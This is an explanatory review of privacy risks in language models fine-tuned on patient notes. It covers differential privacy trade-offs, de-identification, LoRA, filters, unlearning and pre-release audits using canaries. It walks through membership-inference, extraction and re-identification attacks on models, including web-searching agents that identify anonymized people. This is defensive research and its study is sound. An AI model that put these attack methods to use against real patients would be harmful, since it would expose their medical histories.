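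Three other language models also judged the answers and gave the private chatbot 2.86 overall and the model fine-tuned without privacy 2.40. But the private chatbot had gone through the extra stage of preference training, and the judges did not score a non-private model with that training, so the higher score can't be attributed to privacy.

The privacy tests are even less informative. The attacks performed close to chance against all the models, including one that Bhujel deliberately overtrained for 20 epochs to make it memorize. Lu and colleagues had reached an AUC of 0.94 on a similar set of medical conversations. Because the attacks didn't detect leakage even from the overtrained model, the private model's good score is weak evidence that it protects patient data.

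### When patient data makes the model worse

Private and ordinary fine-tuning can also both be worse than doing nothing. Jawad and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B, a small general model, on synthetic clinical notes and then gave it medical exams. The table shows the percentage of correct answers:

| Test | Before fine-tuning | Fine-tuned | Privately fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 42.2 | 28.9 | 28.9 |
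| Clinical Knowledge | 57.4 | 26.8 | 21.5 |
| College Biology | 61.8 | 25.7 | 25.7 |
| PubMedQA | 65.8 | 55.8 | 46.2 |

The untuned model scored highest on every test. The first three tests have four options per question, so guessing gets 25 percent, and both tuned models scored close to that. Private training appears to do no worse than ordinary fine-tuning on MedMCQA and College Biology only because ordinary fine-tuning also ruined the model's exam performance. The tuned models were trained to write notes and might have become better at that, which these exams don't measure.

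A developer should therefore include the untuned model in every comparison. If it performs as well as the tuned one, the hospital can use it without exposing any patient records.

The private run in this table used an ε of 100, which is hardly a guarantee. Jawad and colleagues used stricter privacy budgets in their separate GPT-2 experiment, where real improvement was easier to see. On notes the model had not trained on, its perplexity fell from 52.3 to 11.9 with ordinary fine-tuning and to 26.7 with private training at an ε of 6.37. Measured by loss, that private run achieved a little under half the improvement of ordinary fine-tuning. Even at an ε of 0.22, private training achieved nearly a third.

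### Rare diagnoses

Patients with rare diseases are often the easiest to identify, as Knolle and colleagues found, so they have the most to gain from privacy, but the model may also lose the most accuracy for them. Suppose a hospital has only five patients with a disease, each with a guarantee of ε = 0.1. Together they can change the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^0.5, or about 1.65. If a model trained without them would suggest the disease in 1 percent of relevant cases, a model trained with them can suggest it in at most about 1.65 percent. With ε = 2 per patient, the bound would let the model learn far more from the five, but the noise may still prevent it.

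Dufour and Duncan tested only common diagnoses, so their results can't show how large this effect is. But even among those diagnoses, the F1 score with synthetic notes at ε = 6 fell from 0.59 for high blood pressure, the most common code, to 0.23 for acid reflux, the tenth most common, which still had more than 5,000 cases.

The best evidence on how well privately trained models learn rare facts comes from outside medicine. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, trained GPT-2 on invented facts about the capitals of fictional places. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 epochs. At an ε of 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per epoch for the model to learn it. At an ε of 13 or less, the model learned none of the facts, even those that appeared 900 times in total. The model was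 small and there were only five facts at each frequency, so these thresholds won't carry over exactly to a hospital's data.

A privately trained model may also generate false claims about material it failed to learn. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned the larger GPT-J on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, prompted it to write articles from their titles, and checked the claims in its output against the originals. For recent topics in AI, 37.7 percent of the claims were correct without private training, 33.8 percent at ε = 16 and 31.6 percent at ε = 8. The model had scored 32.9 percent before fine-tuning, so at ε = 8 it had apparently learned nothing usable from the articles.

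Researchers have found that the noise added during training spreads the model's probability over more possible next words, including wrong ones. In a hospital, a model trained this way might learn that a note about a rare disease usually names a drug, but not which drug. It could then write a normal-looking sentence that names the wrong one.

Perplexity may not reflect how often a model makes false claims. On science articles, the private model often had lower perplexity than the non-private one but made more false claims. The perplexity improvements that Jawad's and Khadangi's teams reported are therefore poor evidence of factual accuracy.

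Private fine-tuning did not noticeably damage what GPT-J had learned in pretraining. A hospital's model could therefore keep textbook information about a rare disease. The main loss would be what the hospital's own few cases could have added.

### Starting from public data

Pretraining on public data reduces the accuracy lost to private training because the model has less left to learn from the private data. Gomez and colleagues reprint image-recognition results on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. Models trained privately from scratch were 56.8 percent accurate at ε = 1 and 81.4 percent at ε = 8. Models first trained on a large public collection of photographs reached 94.7 and 96.7 percent.

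These are pictures of things like cats and trucks, so the figures don't predict accuracy on mammograms. A radiology department could expect a similar benefit only if the public images taught the model features that matter in the department's scans, and for a rare tumor there may be no useful public images.

Public text can contain personal information too, so Google trained VaultGemma with differential privacy from the beginning. The model has a billion parameters and a privacy guarantee of ε ≤ 2 per sequence. Each batch contained about 518,000 sequences, which kept the added noise small relative to the summed gradients. Training ran on 2,048 of Google's specialized chips, a scale few hospitals could afford.

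Sinha and colleagues gave VaultGemma the first 50 tokens of each of about a million training passages, and it never reproduced the next 50, even approximately. The earlier Gemma models all reproduced some. But VaultGemma scored 11.2 percent on the trivia test TriviaQA, compared with 39.8 percent for Gemma 3 of the same size. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, it scored 51.8 percent, compared with 71.3 percent. Its developers say it is about as useful as non-private models from roughly five years earlier.

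Ramesh and colleagues found the same weakness when VaultGemma wrote articles about science. Only 39.5 percent of its claims were correct, about the same as for GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model that could not have seen the articles. Ramesh and colleagues still used VaultGemma as their example of private pretraining in September 2026, and no successor seems to have been published.

VaultGemma's privacy guarantee covers Google's pretraining data but not patient notes that a hospital adds later. To protect those notes, the hospital would still have to fine-tune with differential privacy, and it would start from a weaker model than it could otherwise get.

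### Is a large ε worth having?

The argument for a large ε is that it preserves more accuracy and still defeats the attacks tried so far. In Jawad and colleagues' GPT-2 experiment, the attack had an AUC of 0.82 against the model trained without differential privacy and 0.51 at an ε of 6.37. This is better evidence than the tests by Dufour and Duncan or by Bhujel, because the attack clearly worked without the added noise. Even at ε = 100, the attack AUC for Qwen on clinical notes fell from 0.88 to 0.50.

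Leakage in practice can look much lower than the theoretical bound because the guarantee has to hold for the worst possible dataset and for an attacker who knows everything except whether one record was included. A more realistic attacker, such as a relative who has seen a patient's appointment reminder, is much less capable.

But a model that resists one attack may still leak data to a stronger one. ClinicalBERT looked fairly safe until Mireshghallah and colleagues added a reference model to the attack. Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, report the same pattern for differentially private models. They fine-tuned language models at ε = 8 on books, emails, computer code and other non-medical text. The attack's average AUC for each fine-tuning method was between 0.50 and 0.58 when the attacker used the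 public pretrained model as a reference, and between 0.63 and 0.90 when the attacker had a reference model trained in the same way on similar data.

Marek and colleagues conclude that developers need an ε below 0.1, but their own figures give reason to doubt the size of the leak. They report AUCs of up to 0.80 at ε = 0.1, where the guarantee allows at most about 0.55. Either the training did not meet its stated guarantee, or the test detected something other than leakage, such as a difference between the members and non-members. The same problem could have inflated the results at ε = 8. The study is a good reason to test private models with stronger attacks, but it doesn't establish that ε = 8 fails.

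The evidence for a large ε is also incomplete. Jawad and colleagues report only the AUC for their private models, and an average can hide a few exposed patients. A small ε would protect those patients regardless of the average.

How much a large ε matters also depends on what membership reveals. In the earlier HIV clinic example, a relative starts out 20 percent sure that Nora has HIV. Suppose the guarantee covers whole patients and the attacker does as well as the full curve allows at a false positive rate of 0.1 percent. If the attack flags Nora, the relative becomes 43 percent sure at ε = 2, 67 percent at ε = 4 and 91 percent at ε = 8. For the general hospital's model, even a perfect attack would reveal much less about whether Nora has HIV.

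An ε of 8 is therefore reasonable for the general hospital if strong attacks also fail, particularly when the alternative is training without noise. It is much harder to defend for the HIV clinic, especially if the developer plans to publish the weights. Future attackers could then come closer to the theoretical limit on leakage, and the clinic could not withdraw the model.

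## How much do cheaper protections achieve?

Developers who cannot accept the accuracy loss from private training can instead limit leakage by changing the training data, the training method, the finished model or outsiders' access to it. None of these measures puts a mathematical limit on what an attacker can learn, so the case for each depends on how well people have tested it.

### De-identification before training

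De-identification software finds names, dates, telephone numbers and other identifiers in a note and deletes or replaces them. Researchers score these tools by recall, the share of identifiers they find, and precision, the share of removed items that are actually identifiers.

The best recent de-identification tools find about 95 to 99 percent of identifiers. *Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record de-identification* (Kuo, Soltan and colleagues, 2025) tested nine tools on 3,650 British radiology and pathology reports. Microsoft's commercial service best balanced recall (95.0 percent) and precision (92.8 percent). A small Llama model found 99.0 percent of the identifiers, but fewer than 8 percent of its deletions were correct.

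In *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors*, Burkin (2026) removed identifiers by combining fixed rules, a clinical model and a language model that runs inside the hospital. On nursing notes, this combination missed 10 of 889 identifiers (1.1 percent), but nearly half of its deletions were ordinary text. A version that was more cautious about deleting missed 3.5 percent of identifiers and made far fewer wrong deletions.

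Even at 99 percent recall, the software is likely to miss an identifier when a patient has many notes. If Nora's fourteen notes contain ten identifiers each, and the software has an independent 1 percent chance of missing each one, there is a 76 percent chance that it misses at least one. Most of the missed identifiers would do her little harm, though. Of the 6,901 names in Kuo and colleagues' reports, only 31 belonged to patients, and nearly all the others belonged to staff.

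Hospitals can also search each patient's notes for the name on file and remove it. *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text* (Ford, Pillinger and colleagues, 2025) describes an Australian tool that removed every patient name this way. Some tools insert invented names instead of blanks, so a reader cannot tell which name, if any, the software missed. This helps less against a relative, who already knows which name to look for.

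A tool's error rate at one hospital may not hold at another. One tool that Kuo and colleagues tested found only 24 percent of telephone numbers until they adapted it to the hospital's internal extensions. It then found 99 percent, but the share of names it found fell from 98 to 79 percent.

Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026), in *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI*, reported a similar problem with 100 notes from a children's hospital in Texas. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a general-purpose language model, found 96.0 percent of the identifiers. Of the 211 it missed, 61 were local terms such as the hospital's abbreviation or the name of a building. When the team named these types of identifier in the model's instructions, it found 48 of the 61.

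The human annotators had missed local terms too. After experts reviewed the ten notes where the models and annotators disagreed most, the team added 227 identifiers to the original 1,531. On those notes, the model's recall under its original instructions fell from 97.2 to 84.7 percent. The team had picked the worst cases, so the drop would be smaller across all 100 notes. But a hospital that tests a tool only against its own staff's annotations may overestimate the tool's recall.

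### What scrubbed notes still reveal

Even software that removed every identifier would leave the bus, the stage and the wedding in Nora's note. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Paradox of De-identification*, measured how much such details reveal. They removed identifiers from 222,949 notes at a New York hospital and trained a small language model to guess six facts about each note, including the patient's sex, borough and type of insurance. The model guessed sex correctly more than 99.7 percent of the time. Its AUC for borough was 0.78, compared with 0.83 when the notes contained identifiers.

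The team then looked up the guesses in the hospital's full patient database, which they assumed the attacker had, and picked a random person who fit the guesses. Even with this access, the attack identified the right patient at most 0.34 percent of the time, about 37 times the rate for an attacker who guesses the most common value of each fact. Jiang and colleagues' extrapolation to more than 800,000 Americans in cities is not convincing, because more people fit the same guesses in a larger population.

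An attacker with a web-searching language model may not need a patient database to identify someone. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) gave such models 822 synthetic interviews based on real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit and linked to web pages about themselves. The five best setups identified 47 to 48 percent of the people. Wen and Li also masked the names of people, places and organizations in a sample of interviews that the models could identify, and at least one model still identified the person in 85.3 percent of them.

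The interviews were based on public web pages, so these rates don't apply to most patients. When Wen and Li examined 1,250 real anonymized interviews about people's work, they verified matches for only 3.4 percent. But if a local newspaper had reported the accident at the wedding, Nora would be nearly as easy to find as the people from Reddit.

Ford and colleagues conclude that de-identified text poses a very low risk if it stays in a secure research environment. That is plausible, but it does not apply to a model that anyone can download. De-identification also does little to prevent membership inference, as the attacks on models trained on de-identified MIMIC notes showed.

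### Removing copied text

Removing the passages that clinicians copy from note to note should reduce memorization, since repetition is its best-documented cause. Software that looks only for identical sentences will miss copies with small edits, so it is better to compare overlapping runs of words. A twenty-word sentence contains 13 runs of eight words. If a doctor copies the sentence and changes only the last word, 12 runs still match, but changing a word in the middle instead leaves only five. A tool that requires ten matches would therefore miss the copy edited in the middle. Shilov and colleagues found that near copies can contribute almost as much to memorization as exact ones, so the threshold matters. Developers should also remove copies before inserting invented names, because different names make the copies harder to match.

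Removing duplicates doesn't protect a detail that appears only once. Jawad and colleagues' attack identified many training notes after a single training pass. Training for three epochs also shows the model every note three times, even if the developer has carefully removed copies.

Removing duplicate text takes little computing, but some copies are medically useful. If a drug appears in five notes in a row, the patient is probably still taking it. The direct evidence on removing duplicates comes from general text, so it does not show how much a hospital would gain.

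### Stopping training early

Developers often stop training when the model's loss on unseen records stops falling, which prevents the worst memorization. *LoRA-Leak* (Ran, He and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned three language models for ten epochs and attacked them after each epoch. By the tenth epoch, the best attack's AUC could approach 1.0. But after only three epochs, when the loss on unseen text was still relatively low, the best AUC against Llama-2 was between 0.72 and 0.78, depending on the dataset.

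Loss on unseen records is a poor indicator of memorization. If a model memorizes that a patient named Nora fell off a stage, its predictions for other patients hardly change. The average loss on their records can keep falling because the model is still learning useful patterns. The review *Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models* cites earlier findings that models can memorize text without overfitting and memorize rare sequences more than common ones.

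Stopping training when loss on unseen records is lowest has no drawback and is worth doing. Stopping sooner may reduce accuracy, since the Yale-led team's model memorized text before its diagnoses were most accurate.

### Does LoRA prevent memorization?

LoRA freezes each pretrained weight matrix W and trains two small matrices, A and B, whose product is added to it:

W′ = W + AB.

If W is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, it contains about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 4, A has four columns and B has four rows, so the developer trains only 32,768 weights. Some researchers concluded that fine-tuning so few weights left little risk of membership inference. According to Ran and colleagues, one study that reached this conclusion had tried only one attack.

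LoRA still leaves a lot of room for memorization. Ran and colleagues used it to train about 10 million weights, compared with the 7 billion in Llama-2. They trained on at most 10,000 records, so there were at least 1,000 trained weights per record. An attacker can also use the pretrained model as a very good reference model. LoRA's added weights work only with the pretrained model they were made for, so a developer who publishes them normally names that model.

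The team used news articles, chatbot conversations and MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. For each dataset, it tested fifteen attacks on 512 members and 512 randomly chosen non-members. The table shows the AUC for some of the attacks on Llama-2 after three epochs:

| Attack | News | Conversations | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.648 | 0.530 | 0.600 |
| Loss, compared with the pretrained model | 0.705 | 0.583 | 0.609 |
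| Min-K%++ | 0.735 | 0.687 | 0.689 |
| Min-K%++, compared with the pretrained model | 0.765 | 0.721 | 0.775 |

An auditor who used only the loss attack on the model trained on conversations would have found almost nothing. But MedQA contains no patient records, and the team measured the attacks only by AUC.

The study also does not compare LoRA with full fine-tuning. Ilić and colleagues made that comparison, and their attack identified far fewer members when they fine-tuned with LoRA. LoRA therefore probably reduces leakage, but not enough for a developer to rely on it alone.

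The number of trained weights is only part of the explanation. When Ran and colleagues trained different parts of Llama-2 on the news articles and kept the number of trained weights about the same, the best AUC ranged from 0.585 to 0.765.

They also tested four defenses. Dropout randomly switches off part of the network at each training step, and weight decay penalizes large weights. The table shows results for MedQA:

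| Training method | Best AUC | Loss on unseen questions |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA with 5% dropout | 0.775 | 0.950 |
| Strongest weight decay | 0.777 | 0.953 |
| 95% dropout | 0.691 | 0.959 |
| 99% dropout | 0.602 | 0.970 |
| Differential privacy, ε = 10 | 0.527 | 1.090 |

The fourth defense left two types of layer untrained, which lowered the AUC to 0.654 but made the model moderately worse on MedQA. Heavy dropout seems to offer a better trade-off because it raised the loss only slightly, but the loss covers the wording of each exam question as well as its answer, so a small increase does not show that the model still answers correctly. A hospital should check diagnostic accuracy before adopting heavy dropout.

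### Filters and refusals

An output filter blocks answers that contain identifiers or match a training record. Developers can also train or instruct a model to refuse questions about particular people. Neither measure removes anything from the weights, so neither protects a model that people can download.

Filters also miss rewording. Even if a filter blocks any run of 30 matching tokens, the model can still reveal in different words that Nora takes antiretroviral drugs. A filter can itself create a leak if it blocks only text from the training data. An attacker can ask the model to repeat a sentence that may come from Nora's note, and a blocked answer suggests that it does.

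A model can find a person's name even when it refuses to reveal it. When Wen and Li instructed their web-searching models to protect privacy, the share of people the models named fell from 75.1 to 21.6 percent. Among the answers that withheld the name, 58 percent still described what made the person distinctive. In 37 percent, the model had already retrieved the name, so anyone who could read the search results might learn it despite the refusal.

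### Leaks from a chart in the prompt

A model can reveal facts about Nora even if it was never trained on her records. Many hospital systems retrieve passages from a patient's chart and add them to the prompt so that the model can give a specific answer. If that answer reaches the wrong person, the leak comes from the prompt. Neither differentially private training nor removing Nora's records from the training data would prevent it.

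In *MedPriv-Bench*, Guan, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of leak by adding invented sensitive facts, such as suicidal thoughts or homelessness, to published case reports. They then wrote questions that a model could answer better by using those facts. A second model checked whether each answer revealed any of them.

An instruction to protect privacy lowered the share of leaking answers from 89.0 to 61.4 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5, but made no difference for Qwen 3.6. Shorter answers helped more. With the privacy instruction in place, a 100-word limit reduced GPT-5-nano's leak rate from 54.6 to 14.8 percent, and its usefulness score fell only from 4.88 to 4.53 out of 5.

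The team also tried two stronger measures on Med42-v2-8B, a medical model. The table shows how many of the sensitive facts it revealed:

| Protection | Facts revealed | Usefulness, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 3.87 |
| Fine-tuning on privacy-conscious answers | 38.9% | 4.25 |
| Random changes to word choice | 20.5% | 3.03 |

Fine-tuning appears to improve both privacy and usefulness. But the team graded usefulness against the same kind of answers it used for fine-tuning, so the model may only have learned the style of those answers.

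The leakage rates are also approximate. In a sample from seven models, human raters found leaks in 47.3 percent of answers, while the automatic judge flagged 63.7 percent. But for GPT-5-nano, which wrote the longest answers, the humans found more leaks than the judge did.

A more basic problem is that the benchmark doesn't account for who receives the answer. In one example, a patient lives in a car and cannot refrigerate injections. The preferred answer mentions only "proper medication storage", but a nurse planning the patient's discharge needs to know about the car. Hospitals would do better to control which staff can ask about which patients, and which parts of the chart the system retrieves for them.

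### Unlearning

Suppose Nora withdraws her consent after training. The surest way to remove her data is to retrain the model without it. LoRA reduces the computation this takes if the developer used her notes only to train the added weights, because the developer can discard those weights and train new ones without her notes. If the developer used her notes to train the whole model, retraining could take far more computation.

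Approximate unlearning avoids full retraining. Typically, the developer trains the model a little more to make Nora's notes less probable while trying to preserve its other abilities. An auditor can easily check that the model no longer completes the sentence about the wedding, but showing that it retains nothing about her is much harder. In experiments on general language models, researchers have recovered supposedly unlearned material by briefly fine-tuning the model on related text, which anyone with the weights could try. There seems to be little evidence on whether unlearned patient notes stay removed.

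Unlearning can also raise a note's loss too much. In the earlier likelihood-ratio example, Nora's note had a loss of about 2.4 in models trained on it and 2.9 in models that weren't. If unlearning raises the loss to 4.5, the note stands out again, and an attacker may infer that the developer tried to remove it. The developer should aim to make the model behave like one that never trained on her notes, and should check again after further fine-tuning.

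### Restricting access

Keeping the weights inside the hospital rules out the attacks that need a copy of the model. Withholding output probabilities blocks most of the attacks in LoRA-Leak, but Lu and colleagues' membership inference attack lost little accuracy when it used only the generated text.

Query limits make repeated sampling harder. In the earlier example, where each attempt had a 1 percent chance of producing the passage, a limit of 50 attempts would cut the attacker's chance of success to 39 percent. An attacker can get around the limit by opening more accounts. Query limits also do little if the model gives the passage on the first try.

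Contracts can forbid attacks and deter people who have a job or a research grant to lose. They are hard to enforce once someone has downloaded the weights, because the hospital cannot see what that person does with them. A contract that forbids every attack also prevents outside researchers from finding leaks, so it should make an exception for audits.

Hospitals sometimes use federated learning to train a shared model without pooling their notes. Each hospital trains on its own notes and sends only model updates to the others or to a central server, but these updates can still leak text from the notes. *Privacy Leakage in Federated Learning in Radiology Reports* found that attackers could exactly reconstruct 27 to 75 percent of sentences in tests with small batches. The attacker has to see the updates, so the risk comes from a participant or the server rather than from users of the finished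 model.

All these restrictions make research harder to reproduce. Other teams cannot fully test a model they can only query, and the hospital may change the model between studies. A reasonable compromise is to give the weights to approved researchers who sign an agreement, much as PhysioNet does with the MIMIC records. These researchers could run every attack, and the hospital would know who had a copy.

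| Measure | Leaks it addresses | Evidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| De-identification | Names and other identifiers in output; some linkage | Strong for finding identifiers, but free text can still identify people | Lost clinical text and local testing |
| Removing copied text | Reproduction and membership inference | Good for general text, little for clinical notes | Little computing; some loss of medical history |
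| Early stopping | Memorization from overtraining | Good, but leakage starts before accuracy peaks | None at the best point; lower accuracy before it |
| LoRA | Membership inference, partly | Less leakage than full fine-tuning, but still substantial | Low; cheaper than full fine-tuning |
| Heavy dropout | Membership inference, partly | One study, without patient records | Possible loss of diagnostic accuracy |
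| Filters and refusals | Reproduction through the interface | Refusals often hide names the model has already found | Blocked answers; no protection for released weights |
| Short answers | Disclosure of facts from a chart in the prompt | One benchmark with invented facts | Some loss of useful detail |
| Approximate unlearning | Leaks about patients removed after training | Little for patient notes; recovery possible in general models | Extra training and repeated testing |
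| Restricted access | Most attacks by outsiders | Clear for attacks that need weights or probabilities, weaker for text-only attacks | Hosting costs and less reproducible research |

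## How should a developer audit a model before release?

Suppose a hospital wants to fine-tune a language model with 8 billion parameters to draft discharge letters. It has 40,000 notes from 12,000 patients, including Nora, whose wrist it set. The hospital could keep the model for its own staff, let outside clinics query it through an interface, or publish the weights. The hospital and its results are invented, but the calculations show what an audit of this size could establish.

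### Before training

The hospital first writes down whom it is worried about, since each kind of release gives different people access:

| Release | Likely attacker | Access | What the attacker may already have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | An employee with no right to open Nora's chart | Generated text | Her name and the date of her visit |
| Interface | A relative who works at an outside clinic | Generated text, many queries | An appointment reminder |
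| Published weights | Anyone, for as long as copies exist | Everything, including the public model the hospital started from | Possibly her whole chart |

A developer should treat the whole patient, rather than the single note, as the privacy unit. Nora has three notes at this hospital, and anyone who learns that one of them was in the training data learns that she was a patient there. DARE UK also recommends agreeing in advance which facts count as personal. People have to decide whether a prediction is a disclosure, because an attack can show only that the model predicts a fact.

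The hospital then draws 3,000 of the 12,000 patients at random and keeps all their notes out of training. It trains on the other 9,000 patients' notes, about 30,000 in total. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues, 2026) compares this kind of design to a randomized controlled trial. Because the groups are assigned at random, a difference in how the model treats them must come from training or from chance. The hospital should merge duplicate registrations before the draw, or the same person could end up in both groups.

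Holding out a quarter of the patients leaves less data for training, so the hospital may want to retrain on all 12,000 after the audit. But it would then be releasing a model that nobody had audited, and Hayes and colleagues found that retraining can change which records are exposed. The hospital can still use the held-out patients to measure the model's accuracy.

The size of the held-out group limits how low a false-positive rate the audit can establish. If an attack flags none of n non-members as members, the highest false-positive rate p still plausible at 95 percent confidence satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p is about 3/n.

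| Non-members tested, none flagged | False-positive rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

With 3,000 held-out patients, the hospital can support a claim of a false-positive rate as low as about 0.1 percent, but not 0.01 percent.

A developer who has already trained on every patient's records has weaker options. Cebere and colleagues use each record's content alone to estimate how likely it is to have been in the training data, then discount the attack's guesses accordingly. This helps separate leakage from other differences between the training records and the records they are compared with, such as their dates. The correction works only if the two groups overlap enough in content, and the team tested it on images and Wikipedia text, not on medical records.

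*Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (Rossi, Marek and colleagues, 2026) instead uses random strings already in the training data. An auditor can generate new strings in the same format to serve as non-members. Hospital notes might contain suitable specimen codes, but de-identification may have removed them, and sequential codes would not work.

### Planting invented patients

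The hospital also plants canaries, which are records of invented patients. Staff can read and repeat these records freely without exposing anyone.

Early canaries were very simple. *Provably Confidential Language Modelling* (2022) used ten sentences that began "My ID is:" and ended with six random digits, and inserted each one 20 times. After training, the auditor ranks all million possible numbers by how well the model predicts them. The usual score, called exposure, is

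log₂(number of possibilities) − log₂(rank of the true number).

If the true number ranks first, its exposure is 19.9. If it ranks 1,000th, its exposure is about 10.

Random digits look nothing like a clinical note, though. In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) had a language model write the canaries at a high "temperature", a setting that makes it choose unlikely words more often. They fine-tuned the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on Enron emails, with 3,000 canaries in the training data and another 3,000 kept out.

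These canaries revealed more leakage than random tokens, filled-in templates or real emails did. Membership inference worked best on canaries sampled at high temperatures, while reconstruction worked best on those sampled at moderate ones. An auditor who uses canaries from only one temperature range may therefore underestimate the leakage from one of the two attacks.

Our hospital invents 2,000 patients. Half have one note, and half have three notes that share copied passages, as real notes often do. The hospital flips a coin for each patient to decide whether to include their notes in the training data, which adds about 1,000 patients and 2,000 notes. These notes make up about 6 percent of the training data, close to the share in one of Mitchell and colleagues' main experiments. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a developer might use fewer invented notes in a model meant for release.

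These canary notes can describe improbable patients, such as a retired ferry captain who broke a toe kicking a vending machine, but their medical content should be sound. If a note includes a nonsensical drug dose, the model may learn it.

### Running the attacks

To test for extraction, the hospital prompts the model with the first 50 tokens of a note from each of the 9,000 training patients and 3,000 held-out patients, and generates 100 continuations of each. It tests every training patient because a sample could miss rare leaks. If it tested only 3,000 of the 9,000 and found no leaks, it could conclude with 95 percent confidence only that no more than seven patients' notes leak.

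Suppose the model reproduces at least 30 consecutive tokens from the records of 108 training patients (1.2 percent) and 33 held-out patients (1.1 percent). The rates are almost the same, so nearly all the matches are probably stock phrases. Clinicians still read all 108 training matches and find two with private details that were not in the prompt. One match describes Nora's fall from the stage at her daughter's wedding. A model would not produce that detail by chance, so the clinicians can interpret it without a comparison group.

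The hospital repeats the test using only the details on an appointment reminder, because Tonekaboni and colleagues found that results depend heavily on what the attacker already knows. This time it finds no private information.

For membership inference, the hospital can use the untuned model as the reference, as Mitchell and colleagues do, but it should also try other attacks. Lu and colleagues compared a model with its untuned version on HealthCareMagic and identified 1.8 percent of members at a 1 percent false-positive rate. The plain loss attack identified more than twice as many at the same rate.

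Trying several attacks and reporting the best one makes the result look more certain than it is. The hospital therefore uses the canaries to choose an attack, a threshold and a way to combine each patient's notes. It then runs that attack once on 3,000 randomly chosen training patients and the 3,000 held-out patients. It also checks whether the untuned public model's scores alone can separate the two groups. If they can, either the random division went wrong or that model had already trained on some of the notes.

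The attack flags 36 members and 3 non-members when it has access to probabilities. A text-only version flags 9 members and 4 non-members, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### From flags to a lower bound on ε

Differential privacy limits the true-positive rate to e^ε times the false-positive rate, plus δ. Rearranging this gives

ε ≥ ln[(true-positive rate − δ) / false-positive rate].

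Here the rates are 1.2 and 0.1 percent. Their ratio is 12, so with a negligible δ the implied ε is about 2.5. But three false alarms are too few to measure a rate well:

| Group | Flagged | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 36 of 3,000 | 1.2% | 0.84% to 1.66% |
| Non-members | 3 of 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.02% to 0.29% |

A cautious auditor divides the lowest plausible rate for members by the highest plausible rate for non-members. This gives a ratio of about 2.9, which supports an ε of at least 1.1. The calculation uses exact binomial intervals and assumes that the hospital fixed the threshold beforehand and that one patient's result does not affect another's.

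The last assumption is questionable because all the scores come from the same trained model. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) presents an audit that avoids this assumption. Earlier audits trained a model hundreds of times, with and without a canary. This one trains a model once, after flipping a separate coin for each of many canaries to decide whether to include it in the training data. The auditor guesses that the highest-scoring canaries are members and the lowest-scoring ones are non-members, and may decline to guess about the rest.

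If training satisfies ε-differential privacy with δ = 0, each guess has at most an e^ε/(e^ε + 1) chance of being right. This maximum is 73 percent for ε = 1, 88 percent for ε = 2 and 98 percent for ε = 4. The auditor then finds the largest ε that would make the observed number of correct guesses implausible.

Suppose the hospital had decided in advance to guess "member" for the 39 highest scores, and 36 of those guesses were right. This method would then give a lower bound on ε of about 1.5 at 95 percent confidence. The bound is higher than 1.1 because the auditor knows the odds of the coin flip and doesn't have to estimate two separate rates. The bound applies directly to the canaries but is only approximate for the real patients, because the hospital drew groups of a fixed size instead of flipping a coin for each person.

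Both figures are lower bounds on the model's ε. They would be good evidence that the hospital had broken a promise of ε = 1 per patient, but would be consistent with a promise of ε = 8. Because the hospital trained without differential privacy, it has no upper bound on ε, and a better attack could raise the lower bound.

### Why one training run can understate leakage

One-run audits often detect much less leakage than the theoretical limit allows. Steinke and colleagues trained image classifiers with differential privacy at ε values of 1, 2, 4 and 8, but their audits gave lower bounds on ε of only 0.7, 1.2, 1.8 and 3.5. In those audits, the auditor could watch every training step and insert artificial gradients. Audits that used only the final model gave weaker bounds, especially when the training data contained many ordinary records besides the canaries. Adding more canaries did not always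 help, possibly because the model could not memorize them all.

In *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?*, Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett (2025) use three deliberately bad programs to show how a one-run audit can miss serious leaks. The first picks a random person from the data and publishes their record, but an auditor who must also guess about thousands of others does hardly better than chance. The second usually publishes nothing but occasionally publishes everything, so a single run will probably look safe. The third combines everyone's data so thoroughly that an auditor can't work out one person's contribution without knowing the others'.

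Interference, the last problem, also affects canaries. If the records of fifty invented patients all described a fall from a stage, leaving one out would barely change the model. In *Detectability without Interference*, Dagréou, Dorseuil and colleagues (2026) choose canaries that strongly affect their own scores but have little effect on one another's. They tested this only on images, but the hospital can apply the same idea by not building all its canaries from one template.

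*Let's Ask Gauss* (Agrawal, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses each canary's full score, which earlier methods reduce to a yes-or-no guess. The method fits one bell curve to the scores of canaries in the training data and another to the scores of those left out. For an image model trained at ε = 8, it gave a lower bound on ε of about 6.7, compared with 4.7 and 3.3 for two earlier methods. However, the bound is reliable only if the bell curves describe the scores well. The auditor must also see the noisy gradient at every training step, which a developer can arrange but a regulator who receives only the finished model cannot.

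*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (2025) describes an ideal audit as one that needs only one or two training runs, uses only the finished output, and never underestimates the leak. The hospital's canary audit meets the first two criteria but can underestimate the leak.

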